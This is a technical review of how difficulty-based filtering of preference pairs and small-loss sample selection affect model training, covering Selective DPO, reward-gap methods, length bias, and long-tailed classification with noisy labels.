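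The 28 wrong labels that remain after filtering match the selector's own errors. The selector misjudges 80 of the hard pairs. Before filtering, 52 of those 80 had the right label, so training on all 80 would on balance have corrected the selector's mistakes. Filtering removes those 52 and leaves only the 28 with wrong labels. If the same features mislead both people and the selector, as a confident tone might, more wrong labels survive and the result is worse.

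In a real dataset, nobody knows which dropped pairs were errors, and researchers disagree about whether to drop hard pairs. Some get better models by dropping them, and others by training almost entirely on them.

### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues argue that pairs beyond a model's capacity do harm even when their labels are correct. They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the step in DPO training after which the margin stayed above 0.4. They did this for four models, training each on ten different subsets, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order each time.

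This measurement takes a lot of compute because it means testing the model after every update. The paper's method, Selective DPO, instead trains six models on halves of the data and ranks each pair by its average loss under the models that weren't trained on it. This loss has a correlation above 0.92 with the learning order. Selective DPO keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest. In the 1,000-pair example, it would probably keep no hard pairs.

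The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Compared with DPO on all the data, Selective DPO raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. However, a variant of DPO that reweights pairs instead of discarding them achieved about two thirds of Selective DPO's gain on Mistral-7B, with a win rate of 23.7%.

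Part of the gain also reflects longer answers, which judges tend to favour. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for this, and Gao and colleagues still found gains of 12 points for Mistral-7B and 7 for Llama-3-8B on that measure. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge and found no length-controlled gains. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO scored only 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. A gap that large may be due to a failed training run rather than the choice of data.

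Gao and colleagues also conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, a small, carefully curated dataset, and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best share of the data to use. The estimate was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

Better selection could produce the same trend. Each model's filter used that model's own ranking of the pairs, and a larger model may be better at placing wrong labels at the very end. A smaller model would mix them with correct pairs that are too hard for it, so its filter would have to drop more data to remove them. Under either explanation, the small model's filter discards useful pairs. It drops 36% of the dataset and the largest model's filter drops 19%, so at least 17% of the dataset is pairs that the small model's filter drops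 and the largest model's filter keeps.

### What the flip test rules out

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k and training Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the drop.

The failure of this test is evidence only against a large majority of the labels being wrong. If a share q of the labels in a set is wrong, flipping every label leaves a share 1 − q wrong. Flipping the 200 hard pairs in the opening example would replace 70 errors with 130. Even if 60% of the labels were wrong, flipping would leave 40% wrong, which could still do damage. The result is compatible with an error rate of 35%, and also with one of 50%, at which the labels would carry no information and dropping the pairs would do no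 harm.

The test also treats the hardest 40% as a single group, though errors could make up most of the last few percent and be rare elsewhere. The examples Gao and colleagues print suggest something like this. The examples include three pairs from each of three points in the ranking: the easiest, the hardest, and about 60% of the way along, where performance starts to decline.

The pairs at the 60% point have correct labels but are hard because they require particular skills. One prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the right total and the rejected one misreads both numbers, so anyone can check the label with a calculator. Another prompt asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

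Gao and colleagues list "likely mislabeled" among the problems with the hardest pairs. In one of these pairs, the user asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text, and offers three possible answers. The rejected response is "Yes." The chosen response gushes about how fun the World Cup sounds and never picks an option. In most of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is the one with this bubbly style, so the hardest pairs stand out partly because they break a pattern that a model learns from the rest of the data.

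Nine pairs are too few to estimate an error rate. A broader check used ArmoRM, an independent reward model, to score the responses. Its margins were somewhat more negative for the hard pairs, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily. If most of the hard pairs had the wrong label, ArmoRM should have scored the rejected response higher much more often. This is better evidence for Gao and colleagues' view than the flip test, unless ArmoRM makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

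The answer also depends on the dataset. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, which is much noisier than Argilla-7k. They sorted the pairs by the absolute value of a reward model's margin. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the labels in the fifth with the smallest margins and 83% in the fifth with the largest. If GPT-4 is right, the labels on the smallest-margin pairs in HH-RLHF are no more accurate than chance. But GPT-4 may have missed distinctions that the annotators noticed.

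Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the reward difference, so their filter drops close pairs but keeps those on which the reward model strongly disagrees with the label. They trained language models against reward models fitted to the filtered data and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the responses that annotators had chosen. For Llama-2-7B, keeping 60% of the pairs raised the win rate from 80% to 90%. The best share for other models was 40% or 50%. They picked these shares after seeing the test results, which overstates the method's benefit.

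The filter made the reward models more confident, raising the accuracy that their own margins implied, but it hardly changed their accuracy on held-out pairs. Language models often did worse when the filter kept less than half of the data, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model had then learned an oversimplified preference.

### Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects nearly the opposite data. It uses an existing DPO-trained model to compute each pair's implicit reward margin, or gap, and keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

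Qi and colleagues argue that the pairs with the smallest gaps affect training most, because a pair's weight in the gradient falls as its gap grows. Their derivation assumes that no gap is negative, on the grounds that a negative gap indicates a reversed preference, but their method does not exclude negative gaps. It ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before one with a gap of 0.1, even though the model is far less certain about the second pair.

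The method therefore starts with the pairs that a disagreement filter would delete first. In the 1,000-pair example, its 100 pairs would all come from the 134 on which the selector and the label disagree, and about 61% of those 134 labels are wrong. The method still gave good results, although training on so many wrong labels would be expected to do serious harm. The table gives, as percentages, the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench and the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO.

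| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs | DPO: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth in every case. It also beat the full dataset in three of the four DPO comparisons, though by only 0.1 points on SHP, and in one of the four reward model comparisons.

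Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs with the smallest gaps. It scored 70.5%, close to the 71.1% from training on all the pairs. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained reward models on the lowest-margin tenths of HH-RLHF, essentially the same data, and those models did worse than guessing. If most of the labels Qi and colleagues selected had been wrong, their reward model would presumably have done badly too, so most of those labels were probably right.

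The selectors may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on the labels they were checking, so a negative margin meant that a label contradicted the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a selector that wasn't trained on the labels being checked. Its implicit reward is a sum over all the words in a response, so length and phrasing can change the gap regardless of quality. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence that the label is wrong. The selected responses were longer than average, but choosing the longest pairs in Skywork gave a reward model with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for choosing the smallest gaps.

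The most extreme pairs may still contain many errors. On SHP, training on the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave only 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for 10% and 71.1% for 15%. Lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and fewer than 8,000 were enough on Skywork.

Qi and colleagues also report that their method beats Selective DPO when both are restricted to a tenth of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half, and found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. The result shows that the easiest tenth is a poor training set, but the easiest half could still be a good one.

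### Hard pairs without label errors

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate the effect of difficulty by treating a reward model's scores as the true rewards. Easier pairs, those with a larger gap between the true rewards, gave better results for reward models and for language models trained with DPO or GRPO. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

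If easy pairs are better for training even when every label is right, a filter can improve a model without removing any errors. Better results after filtering are therefore not evidence that the discarded labels were wrong. This supports Gao and colleagues' claim that correct pairs can be harmful or at least wasteful.

Wibisono and colleagues' results do not justify dropping every pair that an ordinary selector finds hard. Suppose a pair contains a sound proof and a fluent one with a false step. An oracle would find the choice easy, but a selector that misses the false step would find it hard. A filter based on the selector's margin would discard this pair, even though the results are a reason to keep it.

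Pang and colleagues discuss one way correctly labelled pairs can do harm under DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a quarter as probable, the margin grows and the loss falls, but the model is less likely to write the answer that people preferred. The danger is greatest when the responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. This could also help explain why CRM's ambiguous pairs did so badly on helpfulness, although CRM used them to train a reward model, where this mechanism does not apply directly.

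MixDPO keeps closely rated pairs but trains on them differently. It applies DPO to the UltraFeedback pairs whose quality ratings differ clearly, then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the remaining pairs, of which there are roughly 7,400. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, and it also did better than dropping the closely rated pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6%, lower than DPO's 20.4%.

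This shows that the close pairs contain good responses, but not that their labels are right, because imitation doesn't use the rejected response. If two answers are almost equally good, copying either one should help.

### Hard prompts in self-play

A prompt can be hard even if the choice between two answers to it is easy. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt difficulty in self-play, where a language model generates its own preference data. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. To measure a prompt's difficulty, the researchers sampled ten answers to it and averaged their rewards. A low average means the model usually answers badly.

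They trained models on the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts and on random samples of the same size from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Sample of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

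The hard prompts still improved every model, but by less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Xiao and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, the difference almost disappeared. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the right amount of hard data depends on the model.

Discarding most of the prompts also worked. Trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts, Tulu had a length-controlled win rate of 38.9%, compared with 34.4% when trained on all the prompts and 33.5% when trained on a random 30%. The corresponding Arena-Hard scores were 40.1%, 38.8% and 34.1%. The random 30% did worse than the full set on both measures, so the improvement did not come simply from training on less data.

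Xiao and colleagues tested whether the hard prompts failed because even the best of five answers was poor. They tried choosing the best of 20 answers and, separately, taking the chosen answers from a much larger model. Neither change improved the results meaningfully, so they attribute the problem to the limited capacity of the model being trained. Self-play has no human labelling errors, but the reward model can still pick the wrong answer, and it may do so more often on hard prompts. The experiment does not distinguish this from a lack of capacity.

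### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from using "easy" to mean different things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier work recommended both large margins under a separate reward model and small margins under the language model being trained. The two recommendations are compatible, because a pair can show a clear difference between good and bad answers that the language model has not yet learned. Such pairs are presumably the most useful.

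The method scores each pair by the size of the reward model's margin minus the size of the language model's margin, and keeps the top 40%. Compared with a random 40%, this raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model.

Their score ignores the signs of the margins, and they explain why with a pair that the reward model labelled wrongly. The reward model's margin favoured the incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model's favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the mislabelled pair would look exceptionally valuable. Subtracting their absolute values gives only 0.7. GPT-4's judgments also matched noticeably more of the labels when the selection ignored the signs. The same objection applies to Qi and colleagues' signed gap, at least on datasets with many wrong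 labels.

The studies also differ in how much data they keep and what they compare it with.

| Study | Selector | Data kept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six DPO models trained on halves of the same data | Easiest 50% of pairs | All pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model trained on the same data | Largest margins, 40–60% | All pairs, random share |
| Qi and colleagues | Existing DPO model | Smallest signed gaps, 10% | All pairs, random tenth, easiest tenth |
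| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle reward model | Largest gaps, such as 20% | All pairs, harder pairs |
| Xiao and colleagues | Average reward of ten answers | Easiest 30% of prompts | All prompts, random 30% |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward model and the model in training | Clear but unlearned pairs, 40% | Random 40% |

Together, these results support dropping pairs whose responses really are close in quality, especially for small models. They provide much less evidence about pairs with a real difference that the selector fails to detect. Most selectors rank both groups near the bottom, and only an independent source of labels can distinguish them.

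Combining selectors might help a filter keep hard but correct pairs. *Less is More* (2025) favours pairs with large margins, and merges the margins from external reward models with the implicit margin to reduce the noise in each. But a pair whose margin all the models underestimate would still score badly.

It is also unclear how well data selected with one model works for training another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that selection should adapt to the model being trained. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, tried selectors from three model families on Skywork and got reward-model accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%.

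### What average chat scores can hide

Most of these studies judge success by average scores on chat benchmarks, which can easily miss a loss on hard cases. Suppose 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts require a skill that the filter removed from the training data, and that the model would otherwise win a quarter of its comparisons. If it loses all 40, its overall win rate falls by 1.2 points. With only 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from noise. A small improvement in style on the other 765 prompts would more than cancel it.

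The judge can have the same weakness as the selector. A language model that prefers the fluent proof with the false step will give higher scores to a model that writes such proofs. Gao and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues also suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to decide how much data to discard, so a developer who follows this advice could keep removing hard pairs without noticing the harm.

Discarding hard but correct pairs may do little harm. Hase (2024) reports in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* that a language model did almost as well on college-level science questions after training on third-grade questions as after training on college-level ones. If preferences generalise in the same way, a model could learn to prefer sound reasoning from easy pairs and apply it to hard ones. But judging two long responses is a different task from answering exam questions, and the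 model may learn a shortcut from easy pairs, such as preferring the more polished answer, that fails on hard ones.

More specific tests suggest that the choice of pairs does matter. For all four of Qi and colleagues' main datasets, reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps did better on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs than models trained on the easiest tenth. The advantage was 8.6 points on Skywork and 7.5 on SHP, but only 2.1 on UltraFeedback and 0.1 on RLHFlow. On reasoning pairs, the model trained on Skywork's smallest-gap pairs scored 61%, compared with 84% for the model trained on the full dataset. That low score was probably due mainly to the smaller amount of data, since a model trained on a random tenth scored 63%.

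Selective DPO's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, come closest to showing the loss directly. All four models that Gao and colleagues tested solved fewer problems after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. The difference was 0.8 points for Gemma-2-9B, 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 6.1 for Llama-3-8B. For Mistral-7B, accuracy was 30.4% with DPO and 14.5% with Selective DPO, even though Selective DPO more than doubled the model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

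Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's drop. Mathematics is common among the hard pairs the filter removes, and the model trained on the filtered data often found the right answer but wrote it conversationally instead of in the format the test requires. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, accuracy recovered to 28.6%. The model therefore learned something useful from the extra pairs, though it may have been the answer format as much as the mathematics.

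## Why small-loss selection shrinks rare classes

A network learns common classes first because most of its training examples come from them. If dogs outnumber foxes ten to one, the network will mistake many foxes for dogs early in training, and those foxes will have large losses even when their labels are right. A filter with one loss cut-off for the whole dataset then drops many of them, which leaves the network fewer foxes to learn from.

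Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled images of dogs and 100 of foxes, along with some mislabelled images. The table uses invented retention rates to show how many of the correctly labelled images remain after each of two rounds of filtering and retraining.

| | Dogs | Foxes | Dogs per fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Retention rate, round 1 | 95% | 60% | |
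| After round 1 | 950 | 60 | 16 |
| Retention rate, round 2 | 98% | 40% | |
| After round 2 | 931 | 24 | 39 |

The retention rate for foxes falls in the second round because the network has trained on only 60 of them. After two rounds, the filter has removed 76% of the foxes but only 13% of all correct labels. Co-teaching scores every image again in each epoch, so a discarded fox can return if its loss falls, but the network can learn about foxes only from the few it kept.

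Selecting small-loss examples within each batch shrinks rare classes further. In a common imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, class sizes fall gradually from 5,000 images to 50, so a batch of 128 contains, on average, half an image from the smallest class. With 20% noise, Co-teaching drops about 26 images from each batch. A lone image from the smallest class is likely to be among them, because the network has had few examples of that class to learn from.

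Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, ran Co-teaching on long-tailed data with 20% wrong labels. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, its final accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 73.0% for ordinary training. At 100 to 1, its final accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compared a roughly balanced set of tissue images with a version cut down to a class imbalance of 100 to 1, both with 20% label noise. On the balanced set, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the imbalanced set, it still had higher overall accuracy, 87.6% to 82.5%, but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes.

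The same benchmark shows why moving the cut-off doesn't help. On a set of skin images, Co-teaching kept nearly all the correct labels in the largest class but none in two small classes. The correct labels it discarded from those two classes had larger losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset, so a cut-off high enough to keep them would also have kept most of the wrong labels.

### Distance to a class centre

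*Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) plotted the losses on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and a class imbalance of 100 to 1. In rare classes, the losses did not separate right labels from wrong ones. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found a large overlap between the losses of right and wrong labels even with 20% noise.

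Wei and colleagues argue that a network's internal representation of an image is more robust than its final prediction, which leans towards common classes. Their method, RoLT, therefore replaces the loss with a distance and judges each class separately:

1. Average the representations of all images with a given label to find the centre of that class.
2. Measure the squared distance from each of these images to the centre.
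3. Fit a two-component Gaussian mixture to the distances, and keep the images that probably belong to the nearer group.
4. Recompute the centre from the images kept, and divide the class again.

An image labelled "fox" is now compared only with other images labelled "fox". RoLT still trains on the rejected images, but with softened labels. A quarter of the weight goes to the original label, a quarter to the network's prediction, and a quarter to the class with the nearest centre. The last quarter is spread evenly over all classes.

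To test the distances, Wei and colleagues calculated an AUC for each class in CIFAR-100, again at 100 to 1. The AUC is the percentage chance that a random correctly labelled image lies closer to the centre than a random mislabelled one, so guessing would give 50.

| Noise | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.16 | 93.38 | 82.81 |
| 50% | 92.00 | 87.43 | 73.60 |

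The remedy therefore also works least well where data are scarce. With 50% noise, ranking by distance puts more than a quarter of such pairs in rare classes in the wrong order. The mixture is also hard to fit for rare classes, because it has five parameters and the smallest class in this dataset starts with five images.

RoLT doubled final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise and a class imbalance of 100 to 1, from 27.1% to 54.6%. But on CIFAR-100 under the same conditions, a version of RoLT that also gives rare classes extra weight reached 30.9% accuracy on the common classes and only 6.2% on the rare ones. When that version kept the original labels of the rejected images, accuracy on the rare classes was 3.4%.

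Wei and colleagues also put their selection rule into DivideMix and trained on WebVision, a set of web photographs with real label errors. This raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the original data, 1.7 points at an imbalance of 50 to 1 and 4.9 points at 100 to 1. This is good evidence that the rule helps more as classes become less even, but the rule both uses distance instead of loss and judges each class separately, so these results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

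Zhang and colleagues isolated the second change by comparing their method, which fits a separate mixture to the losses in each class, with a version that fits a single mixture to all of CIFAR-100. With 20% noise and an imbalance of 100 to 1, separate mixtures raised accuracy from 20.3% to 43.9%, and the gain at 50 to 1 was just as large. In the other four settings, the gain was only 2 to 3 points. Removing an unrelated part of the method, a penalty that evens out the network's predictions, also made accuracy fall sharply in the two settings with large gains. Training may be unstable in those settings, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the effect of separate mixtures.

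### Wrong labels that look like rare examples

Yi, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, argue that having few examples of a class also makes its wrong labels harder to recognise. With thousands of varied hedgehog photographs, a network can learn what distinguishes a hedgehog, and a porcupine labelled "hedgehog" stands out. With only a few, it may rely on the spines, and the porcupine then looks as plausible as the real hedgehogs. Yi and colleagues call these labelling errors hard noise. Correcting for class size doesn't solve the problem, because the network would still rely on spines.

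The H2E (Hard-to-Easy) method trains a noise detector on three versions of the data: one with the original class sizes, one with equal sizes, and one in which the rare classes become the common ones. Each version also alters the images to a different degree. Training favours a detector that works well on all three versions, which discourages it from relying on cues that help in only one. H2E then trains the network on blends of two images, giving less weight to the one more likely to be mislabelled, and repeats the process with the improved network.

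The table gives accuracy on photographs of easily confused animals and on photographs of food, both with real label errors.

| Dataset | Imbalance | Ordinary training | DivideMix | H2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | None | 81.3% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Animals | 20 to 1 | 66.1% | 72.4% | 77.0% |
| Animals | 100 to 1 | 53.0% | 47.6% | 66.6% |
| Food | None | 69.4% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| Food | 20 to 1 | 57.2% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
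| Food | 100 to 1 | 44.7% | 42.8% | 58.7% |

DivideMix was the best of the three methods on balanced data and the worst when the class imbalance was 100 to 1. The training sets also shrink as the imbalance grows, which partly explains why all three methods perform worse.

H2E did much better, but LDAM beat it on the most imbalanced animal data, scoring 68.2%. LDAM only requires the network to separate rare classes by a wider margin and doesn't try to find wrong labels. H2E also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors and a class imbalance of 100 to 1, ending at 50.0% compared with 54.5% for ordinary training.

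### The costs of selecting within each class

The general remedy, which Gui and colleagues' theorem also supports, is to compare each example only with others in its class. This requires knowing the class. Image labels distinguish dogs from foxes, but not dogs photographed by day from the few photographed at night. If the night photographs have the largest losses among the dogs, a within-class filter will still drop them first. Someone would have to record the time of day to protect them, and preference labels don't identify any such groups.

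The labels that define a rare class may also be wrong. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 hedgehogs and 20 porcupines, and annotators label 3% of the hedgehogs "porcupine". The porcupine class now has 50 images, of which 30 are hedgehogs. It no longer looks especially rare, and its centre lies closer to the hedgehogs, so a distance filter may discard the real porcupines. A network trained on only 20 real porcupines may also not give them smaller losses than the mislabelled hedgehogs, as an ideal classifier would.

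Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to RoLT in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*. Their method, TABASCO, computes each centre only from images on which the network is confident. It also has a second measure, which compares the network's prediction with the label, and it uses whichever measure divides each class better. However, they acknowledge that in a rare class the mislabelled images may be the more representative ones, in which case selecting by confidence picks the wrong group.

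Errors in the other direction put rare examples in common classes. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors mistaking a rare disease for a common one. If annotators label a porcupine "hedgehog", a filter can at best remove it from the hedgehog class, and the porcupine class is still missing an example.

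Chen and colleagues simulated such errors on CIFAR-10, starting from an imbalance of 10 to 1. With 40% noise, the imbalance in the recorded labels rose to 25 to 1. As noise increased from 10% to 40%, Co-teaching's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary training's accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 59.4%.

Even if a filter ranks the examples within each class perfectly, it still has to drop the right number from each. *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which half of all labels were wrong, but the share was 36% in common classes and 73% in rare ones. Dropping half of every class would discard 14 correct labels from every 100 examples in the common classes and keep 23 wrong ones from every 100 in the rare classes. Mixture models avoid a fixed share, but in rare classes they have to estimate the share from very few examples.

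The same data show that a model can get worse even when fewer of its training labels are wrong. One label-correction method halved the noise to 25%, yet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. CARE left slightly more errors, 28%, but corrected the rare classes better, and accuracy rose to 80.9%. Li and colleagues blame the drop on the next step, which adjusts training for class size, because it amplifies the errors that remain in rare classes.

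### Tests on real label errors

The medical benchmark includes eye photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic damage and specialists later regraded. Trained on the health workers' grades, co-teaching reached a final accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. It matched ordinary training on the three mildest severity levels but failed completely on the two most severe.

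The benchmark also tested MedSSL, a fix that sets a separate selection threshold for each class, softens the labels early in training and adds a term to the loss. The table gives accuracy averaged over the last five epochs on three datasets with real labeling errors. DISC is a selection method that also corrects some labels, and SCE changes the loss function without discarding any examples.

| Method | Eye photographs, set 1 | Eye photographs, set 2 | Chest X-rays |
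|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| DivideMix with MedSSL | 50.7% | 63.1% | 35.0% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DISC with MedSSL | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% |
| SCE | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |

MedSSL helped a great deal, but DivideMix still did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. DISC with MedSSL did best, though SCE scored within about a point of it on two datasets. MedSSL's extra loss term comes from SCE, so the class thresholds may account for only part of the improvement.

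RoLT did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison on photographs with 40% web noise. It scored 24.2% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 16.9% at 100 to 1, while DivideMix scored 49.0% and 34.7%. DivideMix has the advantage of using two networks, and adding RoLT's selection rule to DivideMix had improved its results on WebVision, so the rule may work well only as part of a stronger method.

Li and colleagues' own method, CARE, starts from CLIP, a model already trained on a vast number of captioned images. CARE combines the recorded label with two predictions based on CLIP, and requires closer agreement for rare classes than for common ones. On food photographs with real labeling errors and a class imbalance of 100 to 1, CLIP reached 83.7% with an adjustment for class size and no label correction. Correcting labels by the same rule in every class lowered this to 77.2%. CARE avoided that drop by treating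 the classes differently, but its 84.1% was only 0.4 points higher than the result without label correction.

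## How preference filters shift length, format and topic

A filter can remove less common kinds of content faster than the rest, even though preference labels have no rare classes. Length is the easiest feature to measure. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements excluding ties. In 58.7% of them, one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer response wins 73% of those. Responses that use Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, have a similar advantage, winning about 2.7 times as often as they lose when the other response doesn't use it.

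Suppose a filter processes 1,000 judgements in which the two responses clearly differ in length, and it drops 30% of the wins for shorter responses but only 5% of the wins for longer ones.

| | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Longer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 730 | 270 | 73% |
| Dropped | 36 | 81 | |
| Kept | 694 | 189 | 79% |

The filter has discarded only 12% of the data. If developers retrained the selector on the remaining pairs and it dropped pairs at the same rates again, the longer side's share would reach 83%.

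An unbiased filter can also cause a shift like this. Random errors make up a larger share of the smaller group, as in the earlier example of refusals, so removing them makes the split more lopsided. Suppose annotators flipped 10% of these labels at random. The recorded split of 730 to 270 would then imply a true split of about 788 to 212, with about 79 errors among the recorded wins for shorter responses and 21 among those for longer responses. A perfect filter would drop 29% of the wins for shorter responses and 3% of the wins for longer ones, and the longer side's share would again be 79%.

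### How a selector learns to favour length

A reward model trained on such data learns to add points for length, because length helps predict the labels. Suppose the longer response gets a bonus of 0.8 points, and the chosen response is 0.5 points better apart from length. If the chosen response is the longer one, the margin is 1.3 and the loss is 0.24. If it is the shorter one, the margin is −0.3 and the loss is 0.85, and a filter that drops negative margins removes the pair. The filter keeps a pair with a shorter chosen response only if that response is at least 0.8 points better apart from length.

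A bonus of this size is realistic. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, estimates the annotators' preference for length separately from the quality of the responses. It changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(margin + θd),

where d is 1 if the chosen response is clearly longer, −1 if it is clearly shorter, and 0 otherwise. Training fits θ along with the language model. On MultiPref, θ settled at about 0.8 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 8 billion.

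BA-DPO gives more weight to wins for shorter responses, which a length-biased loss filter tends to discard. With θ at 0.8, a pair on which the language model is still undecided has a gradient weight of 0.69 if the shorter response won and 0.31 if the longer one did.

Models trained with ordinary DPO learned the preference for length. The smaller model's average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase. The DPO models' implicit rewards also predicted held-out labels more accurately when the two responses clearly differed in length, by 13 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. With BA-DPO, this gap was at most 5 points, so the preference for length accounted for much of the gap under DPO. Ferrara and colleagues do not report how often the implicit reward contradicted labels that favored the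 shorter response, which would show directly what a filter based on that reward would drop.

Formatting bias is harder to notice. DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown in their own answers, but it still produced a gap of about 7 points between pairs that differed in Markdown and pairs that did not. A developer who checked only the models' answers could miss a bias that would affect how the models select data.

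### Selective DPO's longer answers

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO, which trains on the easier half of the pairs, tends to favour longer responses, and suggest that bias in the data may be the cause. Their AlpacaEval 2 results are consistent with that tendency. For both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, adjusting for length raises ordinary DPO's win rate but lowers Selective DPO's, so Selective DPO's gains over ordinary DPO are smaller after the adjustment.

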